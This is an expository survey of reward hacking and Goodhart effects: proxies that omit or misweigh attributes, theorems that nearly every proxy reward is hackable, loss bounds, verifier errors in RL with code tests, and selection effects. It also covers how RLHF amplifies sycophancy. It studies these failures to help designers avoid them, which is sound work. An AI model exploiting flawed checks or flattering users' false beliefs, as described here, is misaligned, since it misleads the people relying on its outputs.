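A proxy can include every attribute the target values and still lead to a very bad outcome. The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies proxies that increase with every attribute but weigh them differently from the target. It assumes that the feasible states are bounded. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to a state that is efficient (Pareto optimal) in the attributes, but any efficient state can be the optimum of some such proxy, including the efficient state that is worst for the target. For example, a restaurant robot whose proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction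 completely.

In the logarithmic example, the proxy 99 ln a + ln b is highest at (99, 1), where the target is 4.6, lower than at the start. The loss is finite for any fixed positive weight on b, but no single bound covers all positive weights, because a smaller weight always makes the loss larger. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

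### Limiting the impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, assuming that the target is concave, the resource constraint is convex and both are smooth. One is to forbid the optimiser to change any omitted attribute. The designer then uses the target itself as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at their initial values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. In the logarithmic example, the optimiser would stop at (84, 16) with a target of 7.2, which is below the best possible 7.8 but avoids a collapse. This remedy is difficult to apply because the optimiser has to leave unchanged many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

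The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the optimiser off at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because the optimiser might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny increase in a before the person could react. So the only choice that is safe even in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that the optimiser doesn't waste resources, meaning it may reduce an omitted attribute only as much as the gain in the proxy requires. If the person always builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough moves that raise the proxy also raise the target. At (84, 16) the sensitivities are 1/84 for a and 1/16 for b, so the person should switch the proxy to b. The optimiser then moves back along the budget line towards (50, 50), the best state.

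The optimiser must also be slow compared with the person. If nobody checked until b had risen by 80, the state would be (4, 96) and the target would have fallen from 7.2 to 6.0. With more attributes, the guarantee can end before the best state is reached. If the proxy can hold J attributes, the guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive ones are equally sensitive, even if some other attribute still has too many resources.

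Combining the two remedies removes that limit. At each update, the person gives the optimiser a proxy made of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the others fixed. For example, with three attributes, a logarithmic target and a budget of 90, the state might start at (60, 20, 10). The first update evens out the first and third attributes, giving (35, 20, 35), and the next gives (27.5, 27.5, 35). Further updates approach the best state, (30, 30, 30).

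The person needs to know the sensitivities of all the attributes at each update, including those that are hard to measure. Du and colleagues' cosine rule similarly needs the target's gradient at every step. In the recommendation example, the designers left community well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, but to update the proxy correctly they would have to know how much a small increase in it was worth.

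## The cleaning robot: why almost every proxy reward can be hacked

In the last section, details such as a shared budget, a floor or the shape of the target determined whether the partial proxies did harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether an imperfect proxy can be safe regardless of such details. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the target.

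Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The target rewards for the three rooms, in that order, are [1, 1, 1]. An owner who asks only for the attic and the bedroom gives the robot the proxy [1, 1, 0], and one who asks only for the attic gives it [1, 0, 0]. The gradients of both proxies agree with the target's, with cosines of 0.82 and 0.58.

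Suppose first that the robot picks a set of rooms and cleans exactly those. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is then hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, while the target scores the bedroom and kitchen higher, 2 to 1. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, the gap is at least 1, and the other set can make up at most 1 on the target by including the kitchen, so the two sets may tie on the target but their order never reverses.

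The proxy [1, 1, 0] is also hackable once the robot can randomise. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, it scores 1 on the target and 0 on the proxy. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the target reward.

| Policy | Target [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
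|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] was safe only because the robot had to clean whole rooms. If the robot can randomise, two policies can differ on the proxy by as little as we like, so a proxy that omits a room of any value will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. For example, if the kitchen were worth only 0.01, cleaning just the attic 0.5% of the time would still score higher on the proxy than cleaning just the kitchen, but lower on the target.

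A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be hacked. Let the target reward be [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and let the proxy be [1, 1, 1], which just counts rooms. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would rank the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. If the robot can randomise, the proxy can be hacked even when the kitchen is worth 2. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen three-quarters of the time scores 0.75 on the proxy and 1.5 on the target, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

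### Hackable, trivial and equivalent rewards

Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

We can call these two policies a reversed pair. A tie on either reward doesn't count.

Two kinds of reward are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same value, so it can't rank any pair the wrong way. A proxy equivalent to the target ranks all the policies in the same order as the target does. The remaining question is whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

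One natural candidate is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, a proxy that keeps all the target's ties and turns some of its strict preferences into ties. With whole rooms, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] in this setting, but it is not a simplification, because it gives different rewards to the attic and the kitchen, which the target values equally.

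Equivalent rewards can look very different. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which develops measures of distance between rewards, cites a theorem that lists every way they can differ. A designer can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The third option is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The bonuses and deductions cancel over time, except for an amount that depends only on where the agent starts.

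Potential shaping would have prevented the failure in Marklund and colleagues' waypoint example, where the proxy rewarded the agent for every step it stayed at the waypoint. A bonus for arriving and an equal penalty for leaving would have given no reward for staying and left the ranking of policies unchanged.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. The set of all policies is one example. On such a set, two nontrivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Nontrivial simplifications are therefore impossible.

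The paper's abstract states more strongly that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", but this omits equivalent rewards. For example, a non-constant reward and twice that reward are unhackable.

The proof begins with the fact that expected reward is linear in the visit counts, so changing the counts by d changes the expected reward by the inner product of d with the list of rewards.

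Next, Skalse and colleagues show that within an open set of policies, the visit counts can change slightly in any direction the environment allows. Every policy in an open set takes each action with positive probability, so it visits every state. The probability of an action in a state is that action's count divided by the total count for the state, so the visit counts determine the policy. Different policies therefore have different visit counts, and invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, implies that the visit counts of an open set of policies also form an open set.

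For the last step, project both rewards onto the directions in which visit counts can change, and scale the results to length 1. This doesn't affect how either reward ranks policies. The projections aren't zero, because neither reward is trivial. Call the results u for the target and v for the proxy, and let c be the cosine between them. Now change the visit counts by ε(u − v), where ε is small and positive. The two rewards, on their new scales, change by

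target: ε(u·u − u·v) = ε(1 − c)

proxy: ε(v·u − v·v) = −ε(1 − c).

If c is less than 1, the target rises and the proxy falls, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If c equals 1, then u and v are identical and the rewards are equivalent. (The original proof takes a slightly different route and shows that two unhackable rewards must tie exactly the same policies.)

At a cosine of 0.99, the target changes by +0.01ε and the proxy by −0.01ε. The robot's proxy has this cosine if it assigns the kitchen a reward of 0.73 instead of 1. A robot that cleans the attic 80% of the time then scores 0.8 on both rewards, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 1 on the target and 0.73 on the proxy.

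This result is consistent with the guarantee for small steps along the proxy's gradient. The direction v − u, which raises the proxy and lowers the target in this proof, is 86° away from the proxy's gradient when the cosine is 0.99. The theorem requires only one direction that has opposite effects on the two rewards, and few directions do. The probability that a small change in a random direction has opposite effects is the angle between the rewards divided by 180°. This is 4.5% at a cosine of 0.99, 20% for the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 30% for [1, 0, 0].

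The proof is easier for policies that can remember the past, such as the result of a coin toss at the start. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. For the robot, these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. Any other policy has the same target value as some random mixture of these two, and the same proxy value as some possibly different mixture. If the mixtures differ, any mixture between them forms a reversed pair with the policy. For example, always cleaning only the kitchen has the same target value as cleaning everything a third of the time, but the same value on the proxy [1, 1, 0] as never cleaning. Cleaning everything a sixth of the time lies between these. A robot that does this scores 0.5 on the target and 0.33 on the proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the target and 0 on the proxy.

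This argument doesn't carry over directly to policies without memory. In a corridor, tossing a coin once and then walking left or right the whole way is different from tossing a new coin at every step.

Both proofs depend on linearity. Joar Skalse points out in a later blog post about the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that ordinary functions can be unhackable without being equivalent. An example is max(0, x) and tanh x, an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere. The two functions never put a pair of numbers in opposite orders, although max(0, x) is 0 for every negative number. A linear function can't be flat in one region unless it is flat everywhere.

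### Restricting the policies

A designer might not care about reversals among policies that no competent training method would produce. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller sets of policies. One contains the policies whose expected reward is within some tolerance of the best. The other contains nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. Both sets contain open sets, so the theorem still applies.

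The robot example shows that these restrictions help little. On the proxy [1, 1, 0], a policy that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2, the maximum. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom 99.5% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 1.99. On the target, the first scores 2 and the second scores 2.99. A stricter tolerance would shrink the difference on the proxy, but the difference on the target would stay close to 1.

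Among nearly deterministic policies, always cleaning the attic has a value of 1 under both the proxy and the target, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen 99% of the time has a proxy value of 0.99 and a target value of 1.98.

Skalse adds in a post that the theorem also covers the set of policies close enough to a given base policy. Constraining the KL divergence from the base policy therefore can't make a proxy unhackable, though it can limit how far the target reward falls.

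However, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is finite, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, every target has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the target into its opposite and stops when two policies with different values under the target first become tied. No two policies have reversed order by that point, so the reward there is unhackable.

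If the robot cleans only whole rooms and the target is [1, 1.5, 2], for example, we can raise the kitchen's reward to 2.5, where the kitchen alone ties with the attic and bedroom together. The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] is unhackable, but any higher reward for the kitchen would rank it above the other two rooms together, reversing the target's order. Skalse notes in the post that a proxy found this way may be almost the same as the target, so the result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

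The existence theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original statement omits this condition. Suppose the robot can clean only the attic, and its three policies are to clean it never, half the time or always. Every non-trivial reward ranks these policies in either ascending or descending order, so two such rewards are either equivalent or hackable. A reward that ties any two of the policies ties all three. The paper treats the omission as a minor oversight, since few policy sets of interest lie on a line.

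A proxy may or may not be hackable on an infinite set of policies that contains no open set. If the robot randomises over the kitchen only, and always or never cleans each of the other rooms, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable for the target [1, 1, 1]. A higher proxy means at least 1 more from the attic and bedroom, which offsets any loss from the kitchen. If the robot randomises over the attic instead, the set again includes the reversed pair from the table, so the proxy is hackable.

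This case may matter for neural networks. If a network has fewer weights than the policy space has dimensions, the policies it can produce contain no open set. The theorem about visit counts then doesn't apply directly, but an argument about gradients still can.

### From positive cosines to identical directions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives that argument while studying a different kind of proxy, a world model, which is a learned simulation of how an environment responds to actions. The paper calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. Changing the world model changes each policy's visit counts, so the linear argument no longer works. The paper instead compares the gradients of the two expected rewards with respect to the policy's action probabilities.

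Suppose at some policy there is a direction in which one expected reward rises and the other falls. Small steps forwards and backwards along it give two policies that form a reversed pair. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients are nonzero and don't point exactly the same way. If they point in exactly opposite directions, either gradient will do. Otherwise, we can solve for a direction that changes one reward at a rate of +1 and the other at −1.

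In the only remaining case, the gradients are positively proportional throughout the open set, so they point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero, though their lengths may differ. The paper proves that the two expected rewards are then equivalent. Excluding every reversal requires the cosine between the gradients to be exactly 1 at every policy, whereas gradient agreement only requires it to be above 0.

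The first lemma assumes only that the objectives are smooth and that there is room to move in any direction. It therefore also applies to the weights of a network, if we take the gradients with respect to those weights. The proof of the second lemma uses two further facts about expected reward. Expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, and policies with equal expected reward form a connected set.

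A straight ridge with two hills shows why connectedness matters. Suppose the proxy is 2 on the western hill and 1 on the eastern hill, and the target has these values reversed. Both objectives can still slope the same way at every point, so the cosine between their gradients is 1 wherever the ground isn't level. Yet the proxy is highest on the western hill, where the target is only 1. This can't happen in a finite decision problem with all policies available, because the policies with a given expected reward form a flat, connected slice through a convex region of visit counts. For a neural network, the set of weights that give a particular expected reward isn't guaranteed to be connected.

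Together, the lemmas show that any two world models are exploitable on a policy set that contains an open set, unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The theorem on rewards follows as a special case, but the result for finite policy sets doesn't carry over to world models. The paper constructs a problem with three policies. Under any world model, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third falls between them. Every world model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so a designer can't find an unexploitable model that isn't equivalent to the true one.

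### Whether an optimiser meets a reversed pair

All these theorems show that a reversed pair exists somewhere. An optimiser may never move from one policy of the pair to the other.

Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room half the time and follows the gradient of the proxy [1, 1, 0]. It raises the probabilities for the attic and bedroom to 1 and leaves the kitchen's at 0.5, so the target rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5. The proxy is hackable, but this run never lowers the target. It fails only in the weakest sense, by ending below the maximum of 3.

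When time is limited, steepest ascent on the proxy can lead from one policy in a reversed pair to the other, which the target ranks lower. Suppose the robot has two hours, the attic takes two hours, and the other rooms take one hour each. The robot starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and its proxy is [1, 0, 0], which rewards only the attic. Because those two rooms already fill its time, it can clean the attic more often only by cleaning them less. Steepest ascent therefore leads straight to cleaning the attic alone, and the target falls from 2 to 1. The starting and final policies are the same two that showed the proxy to be hackable.

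Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes, because nobody can reliably predict it for a modern reinforcement learning run. They acknowledge that this makes their definition "arguably too strict". The definition is also symmetric, so it treats a policy that scores low on the proxy and high on the target as no less of a problem than the reverse. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so it matters little that such a policy exists. A simple policy with a low proxy score and a high target score is more worrying. Training may find it early, which would give the designer confidence in the proxy, and then abandon it for a policy that scores higher on the proxy.

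Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a training run contains a reversed pair. They study language models that earn a reward of 1 whenever an automatic check accepts an answer, such as when the model's code passes a set of tests. They assume the check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the check accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The proxy is p, and the target, the probability of a correct answer, is p(1 − q).

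Steepest ascent never lowers p. Moya and colleagues prove that the run contains a reversed pair exactly when, at some moment,

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the check accepts more answers. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q starts at 0.2, so the target starts at 0.4. If q rises to 0.3, the target rises to 0.42, but if q rises to 0.4, the target falls to 0.36. The target stays at 0.4 if q rises to one third.

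The inequality is equivalent to the gradients of proxy and target having a negative inner product at that moment. It may hold late in a run even if it doesn't hold at the start. Moya and colleagues split the growth of q into two parts. Other things equal, the first gets stronger as q rises, because when more errors are accepted, more of the reward comes from errors, which encourages more of them. The second can be negative and may outweigh the first, so q won't necessarily grow.

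### How much a reversal can cost

The theorem also sets no minimum size for the reversal. A pair that differs by only a billionth on each reward is enough to make a proxy hackable. The theorem applies at a cosine of 0.999 just as it does at 0.1, so we can't use it to distinguish a good proxy from a bad one.

Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore "cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second needs evidence about the path and the size of the loss. They caution against strong conclusions and recommend using a learned reward to train a policy that people test before deploying it. They also conclude that if a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a proxy for everything its designer values, the pair will invariably be hackable. That is correct by their definition, but it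 may matter little, as the dishwashing robot shows.

*STARC* gives bounds on the loss. Take any two policies where the proxy ranks the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second can then lower the target by at most

U × (range of the target) × (distance between the rewards),

where the range is the difference between the target's best and worst values, and the distance is the one between the standardised rewards, after removing the differences that don't affect the ranking. Some such pair also loses at least L times the same product. Both constants are positive and depend on the environment and the choice of distance, but not on the two rewards. In a given environment, then, a small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that a costly pair exists.

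Suppose the robot's proxy is [1, 1, 1 − e], which undervalues the kitchen by e. The worst switch gives up the kitchen and gains just enough elsewhere to keep the proxy reward unchanged, which lowers the target by e. At a cosine of 0.99, e is about 0.27, or 9% of the target's range of 3. When the proxy ignores the kitchen, e is 1 and the loss is a third of the range.

The constant U can be large in other environments. The two rewards in the waypoint example were only 5° apart, which puts the unit vectors at a distance of about 0.09. Optimising the proxy there took the target from its highest value to its lowest. A bound of the same form would need a U of at least 11. (That example uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals, but the geometry is the same.)

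*STARC* also tests how well such distances predict the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for a standard version of the paper's measure, 0.87 for the best simple variant, and 0.78 for an earlier measure.

This seems to conflict with the result of Karwowski and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.29 between the angle and the size of the drop in the target. But the two experiments used different problems and measured different things. A drop is the fall from the target's highest value on the path, whereas the loss in *STARC* includes any shortfall from the best attainable value, even if the target rose throughout. The distance between the rewards may therefore be a good guide to how far the final policy falls short without being a good guide to whether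 stopping earlier would have helped.

### Tolerating small reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax their definition. One is to count a reversed pair only if its target values differ by more than ε. The other is to count the policies the proxy misorders, weighting each by how likely an optimiser is to encounter it, which requires assumptions about the optimiser. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition goes further and considers only policies that result from optimising the proxy.

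*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version with a tolerance. It calls two world models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε under each model, in opposite directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the two models' probabilities for any set of next states can differ. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. The paper proves that no reversal larger than ε on both sides is possible if the effective horizon is at most

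H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. If the model is a hundred times more accurate, the safe horizon is 101 steps. The paper also gives a simpler rule that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which yields 10 and 100 steps.

We can adapt the proof to rewards. Suppose the proxy and target values of every policy differ by at most B. Suppose also that one policy's proxy value is higher than another's by more than ε, while its target value is lower by more than ε. These two differences add up to more than 2ε. Their total also equals the sum of two gaps between proxy and target, one for each policy, so it can't exceed 2B. The proxy and target therefore can't rank two policies in opposite orders by more than B each.

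If a proxy reward is wrong by at most e at any step, B is e/(1 − γ), and the safe horizon is ε/e. An error of 0.01 with a tolerance of 1 allows 100 steps, compared with 11 for a world model with δ = 0.01. An error in a reward adds the same amount each time it occurs, but an error in a world model can also put the agent in the wrong state for all the steps that follow.

However, the relaxed definition counts a reversed pair only if the differences on the proxy and the target both exceed the tolerance, so when the proxy is a reward, it can miss large losses on the target. For the robot's proxy [1, 1, 0], no pair is reversed by more than 0.5 on both, so the proxy passes with ε = 0.5. Yet one of the reversed pairs above gains 0.01 on the proxy and loses 0.99 on the target. The relaxed definition ignores that pair, although an optimiser close to the proxy optimum may make this kind of trade, as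 the quadratic losses showed. Skalse and colleagues' version would count the pair, because it depends only on the difference on the target.

A tolerance on both sides also depends on the proxy's units. Multiplying the proxy by 1,000 leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but makes almost any difference in proxy reward exceed ε. Comparing two world models avoids this problem because both use the same reward function. A designer comparing two different rewards would first have to put them on a common scale.

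### Checking only two policies

Another way to weaken the requirement is to check only the policies that somebody might use. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare the best policy on the proxy with a reference policy. People judge which of the two behaved better in a series of examples, and the method learns a correction to the proxy from their judgements. It then trains a new policy on the corrected proxy and repeats the comparison.

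Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well on the target as the reference policy. The corrected proxy is then unhackable relative to those two policies. The proof assumes error-free judgements that reflect how far each example falls short of optimal behaviour, a corrected reward that fits all the judgements, and comparisons that cover everything the two policies might do. The result does not restrict how the proxy ranks any other policies.

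Using simulated judgements with some noise, the method produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four simulated environments tested. But in a simulation of insulin treatment, optimising the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse.

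## Selecting the top scorers: how correlation weakens in the tail

A proxy that ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order may still work well on average, depending on how often it disagrees with the target and by how much. The simplest case to study is one where the optimiser takes no steps and only keeps the items with the highest proxy scores from a fixed pool. Universities select applicants by exam marks this way, and developers use best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a learned reward picks one. Optimisation pressure here means how strict the selection is. With N = 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of what the model would write, as ranked by the reward.

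### A score with normal error

Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart with a score that equals the target plus independent, normally distributed error. Suppose applicants' ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exam adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75. The variance of the scores is then 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625, so their standard deviation is 1.25 and their correlation with ability is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

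An applicant who scores 2.5 might have an ability of 3.25 and have had a bad day, or an ability of 1.75 and have had an equally good day. The two errors are equally likely, but abilities near 1.75 are more than 40 times as common as abilities near 3.25. High scorers are therefore more likely to have had good luck than bad luck.

To find the average, standardise both variables, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The part of the target that the proxy leaves unexplained is T − ρP. Its covariance with P is ρ − ρ × 1 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. This remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score, and

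E[T | P = p] = ρp.

A score of 2.5 is two standard deviations above the mean, so the expected ability is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the expected luck is the remaining 0.9. At a score of 5, the expected ability is 3.2 and the expected luck is 1.8. Stricter selection raises both, but their ratio stays at 16 to 9, the ratio of their variances.

### Why the top scorer is rarely the best item

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis 2014), which Gregory Lewis wrote for the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, looks at the same effect through rankings. Fast serves help tennis players win, yet the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. Perhaps a player can focus too much on serving and neglect other skills. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but finds the pattern too widespread for them to explain every case.

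The more general explanation is that a scatter plot of two correlated variables roughly fills a tilted ellipse. Because the ellipse has rounded ends, the point furthest to the right, with the highest score, is not the point at the top, with the highest target. For example, take two standardised normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. On the ellipse where the highest score is 3, the point with that score has a target of 2.4. The highest target on the same ellipse is 3, where the score is 2.4.

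Lewis also explains the effect by counting people. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. For every 10 people at four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, there are around 500 at three. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Adding the two traits gives totals of 5.5 and 6, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group. But people in the smaller group are still richer on average, by the amount that one standard deviation of intelligence adds.

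Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) discusses one of Lewis's plots of grip strength against arm strength. The person with the strongest arm was fifth or sixth in grip. A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that the ten people with the next-strongest grips had weaker arms on average than the strongest gripper, although one of them had the strongest arm of all. Someone who wanted the person with the strongest arm but knew only grip strengths should therefore still choose the strongest gripper. Lewis draws the same conclusion about charities. The charity that looks best probably isn't the best, but nobody knows which other one is better, so "your best bet remains your estimate".

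The chance that the top scorer is also the best item falls as the pool grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay on Gwern's website, estimates by simulation that an even chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 for a pool of 10 and 0.91 for a pool of 100. However, the essay's simulations also show the top scorer's advantage over a random pick growing with the pool. At a correlation of 0.25, the top scorer is the best item 58% of the time in a pool of 2, or 1.16 times the random chance, and 11% of the time in a pool of 20, or 2.2 times the random chance. The essay gives the limiting chance as 1/n, the same as for a random pick from n items. Both chances do approach zero, but that limit does not account for the growing advantage.

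A larger pool is better if the goal is to choose an item with a high target value, rather than the very best item in the pool. The highest of 10 standard normal scores averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected target value of the top scorer therefore rises from 1.23 to 2.01.

### Range restriction

The correlation between proxy and target also shrinks among the selected items. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and we keep only the items that score above 2. Their mean score, h, is the height of the normal curve at 2 divided by the area beyond it, 0.0540/0.0228, or about 2.37. The variance of their scores is 1 + 2h − h², or about 0.114, compared with 1 in the whole pool.

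The target is still 0.8 times the score plus the remainder, and selecting on the score doesn't affect the remainder, whose variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Among the selected items, the variance of the target is therefore 0.64 × 0.114 + 0.36, or about 0.433. The correlation is

0.8 × √(0.114 / 0.433) ≈ 0.41.

| Keep items scoring above | Share kept | Correlation among them | Mean target | Mean target if the same share were chosen by the target |
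|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.41 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.28 | 3.38 | 4.23 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. An extra point of score goes with an extra 0.8 of target both above and below the threshold, and the scatter around that line has the same standard deviation of 0.6. But the selected scores differ so little that most of the variation in their targets comes from the scatter. An admissions test can thus predict ability well among all applicants but poorly among those admitted, so judging the test only by admitted students would underrate it.

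The mean target rises all the way down the table, and it rises faster as the correlation falls. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 adds 0.58, and moving it from 3 to 4 adds 0.75. The mean is always 20% below what selecting by the target itself would achieve, so the absolute shortfall grows from 0.16 to 0.85. This is failure only in the weakest of the three senses, because the mean target never falls as selection gets stricter.

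Selection can also create a correlation where there was none, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Another commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of American college admissions tests. Mathematical and verbal scores are positively correlated across all students but negatively correlated within a school, because a school tends to attract students with similar totals. In the exam example, the score is likewise a total of ability and luck, which are independent among all applicants. Among those who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, ability and luck have a correlation of −0.78, because admitted students with less ability usually needed more luck.

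Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, showed that two normal variables with any correlation below 1 are asymptotically independent. This means that the probability that one variable exceeds a threshold, given that the other does, tends to zero as the threshold rises (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*). At a correlation of 0.8, 43% of the items with a proxy above 2 also have a target above 2, but only 16% of those with a proxy above 4 have a target above 4.

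Despite the name "asymptotic independence", a very high proxy score still carries information about the target. Only 0.003% of all items have a target above 4, but such a target is about 5,000 times as likely among items with a proxy above 4. When both thresholds are 2, it is only 19 times as likely. de Carvalho and Ramos describe a second measure of dependence for cases where the link vanishes in the limit but can remain strong at high thresholds. For normal variables, this measure equals the ordinary correlation.

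With other distributions, correlation can hold or even strengthen in the tail. One of Lewis's commenters simulated a predictor with very widely spread values and an outcome equal to the predictor plus normal noise. The most extreme predictor values went with the most extreme outcomes, because the noise was tiny compared with the gaps between predictor values. Another commenter noted that different sectors of the stock market, which move fairly independently in ordinary times, tend to crash together.

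### The covariance identity

A hard threshold gives every item above it the same weight, however high its score. A smoother method weights each item in proportion to exp(λ × proxy), where λ sets the optimisation pressure. The weights are equal at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 each extra point of proxy score multiplies an item's weight by e, or about 2.7.

The same formula describes training with a KL penalty. Suppose we want the distribution π that maximises the expected proxy minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the starting distribution. Write π_λ for the reweighted distribution and Z for the average of exp(λP) at the start. Substituting the definition of π_λ into the KL divergence turns the objective into

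(log Z − KL(π, π_λ)) / λ.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the best choice. Training only approximates this distribution. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, nobody can sample from it exactly for a language model, because that would require summing weights over every possible continuation of a text.

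To find how the expected target changes with λ, write it as

E_λ[T] = E[T exp(λP)] / E[exp(λP)],

where the averages on the right are over the starting distribution. The denominator is Z. By the quotient rule, the derivative with respect to λ is

E[TP exp(λP)]/Z − (E[T exp(λP)]/Z) × (E[P exp(λP)]/Z).

Each fraction is an average under the reweighted distribution, so the derivative is E_λ[TP] − E_λ[T] E_λ[P], the covariance of target and proxy under that distribution. Gaikwad (2025) uses this identity in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* to state when a proxy can rise while the true value stalls or falls.

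At λ = 0 the identity gives the covariance at the starting distribution. Ye and Benton used this covariance to approximate a small training step, and it corresponds to the inner product between two gradients. But it is only the first term in the total change, which is the sum of the covariances along the whole path from 0 to λ.

The identity holds for any property of the items, including unwanted ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies it to a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a share q of the model's answers to a question agree, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. With q = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, agreement initially rises at a rate of 0.045 per unit of λ. When q is close to zero, the initial rate is also close to zero.

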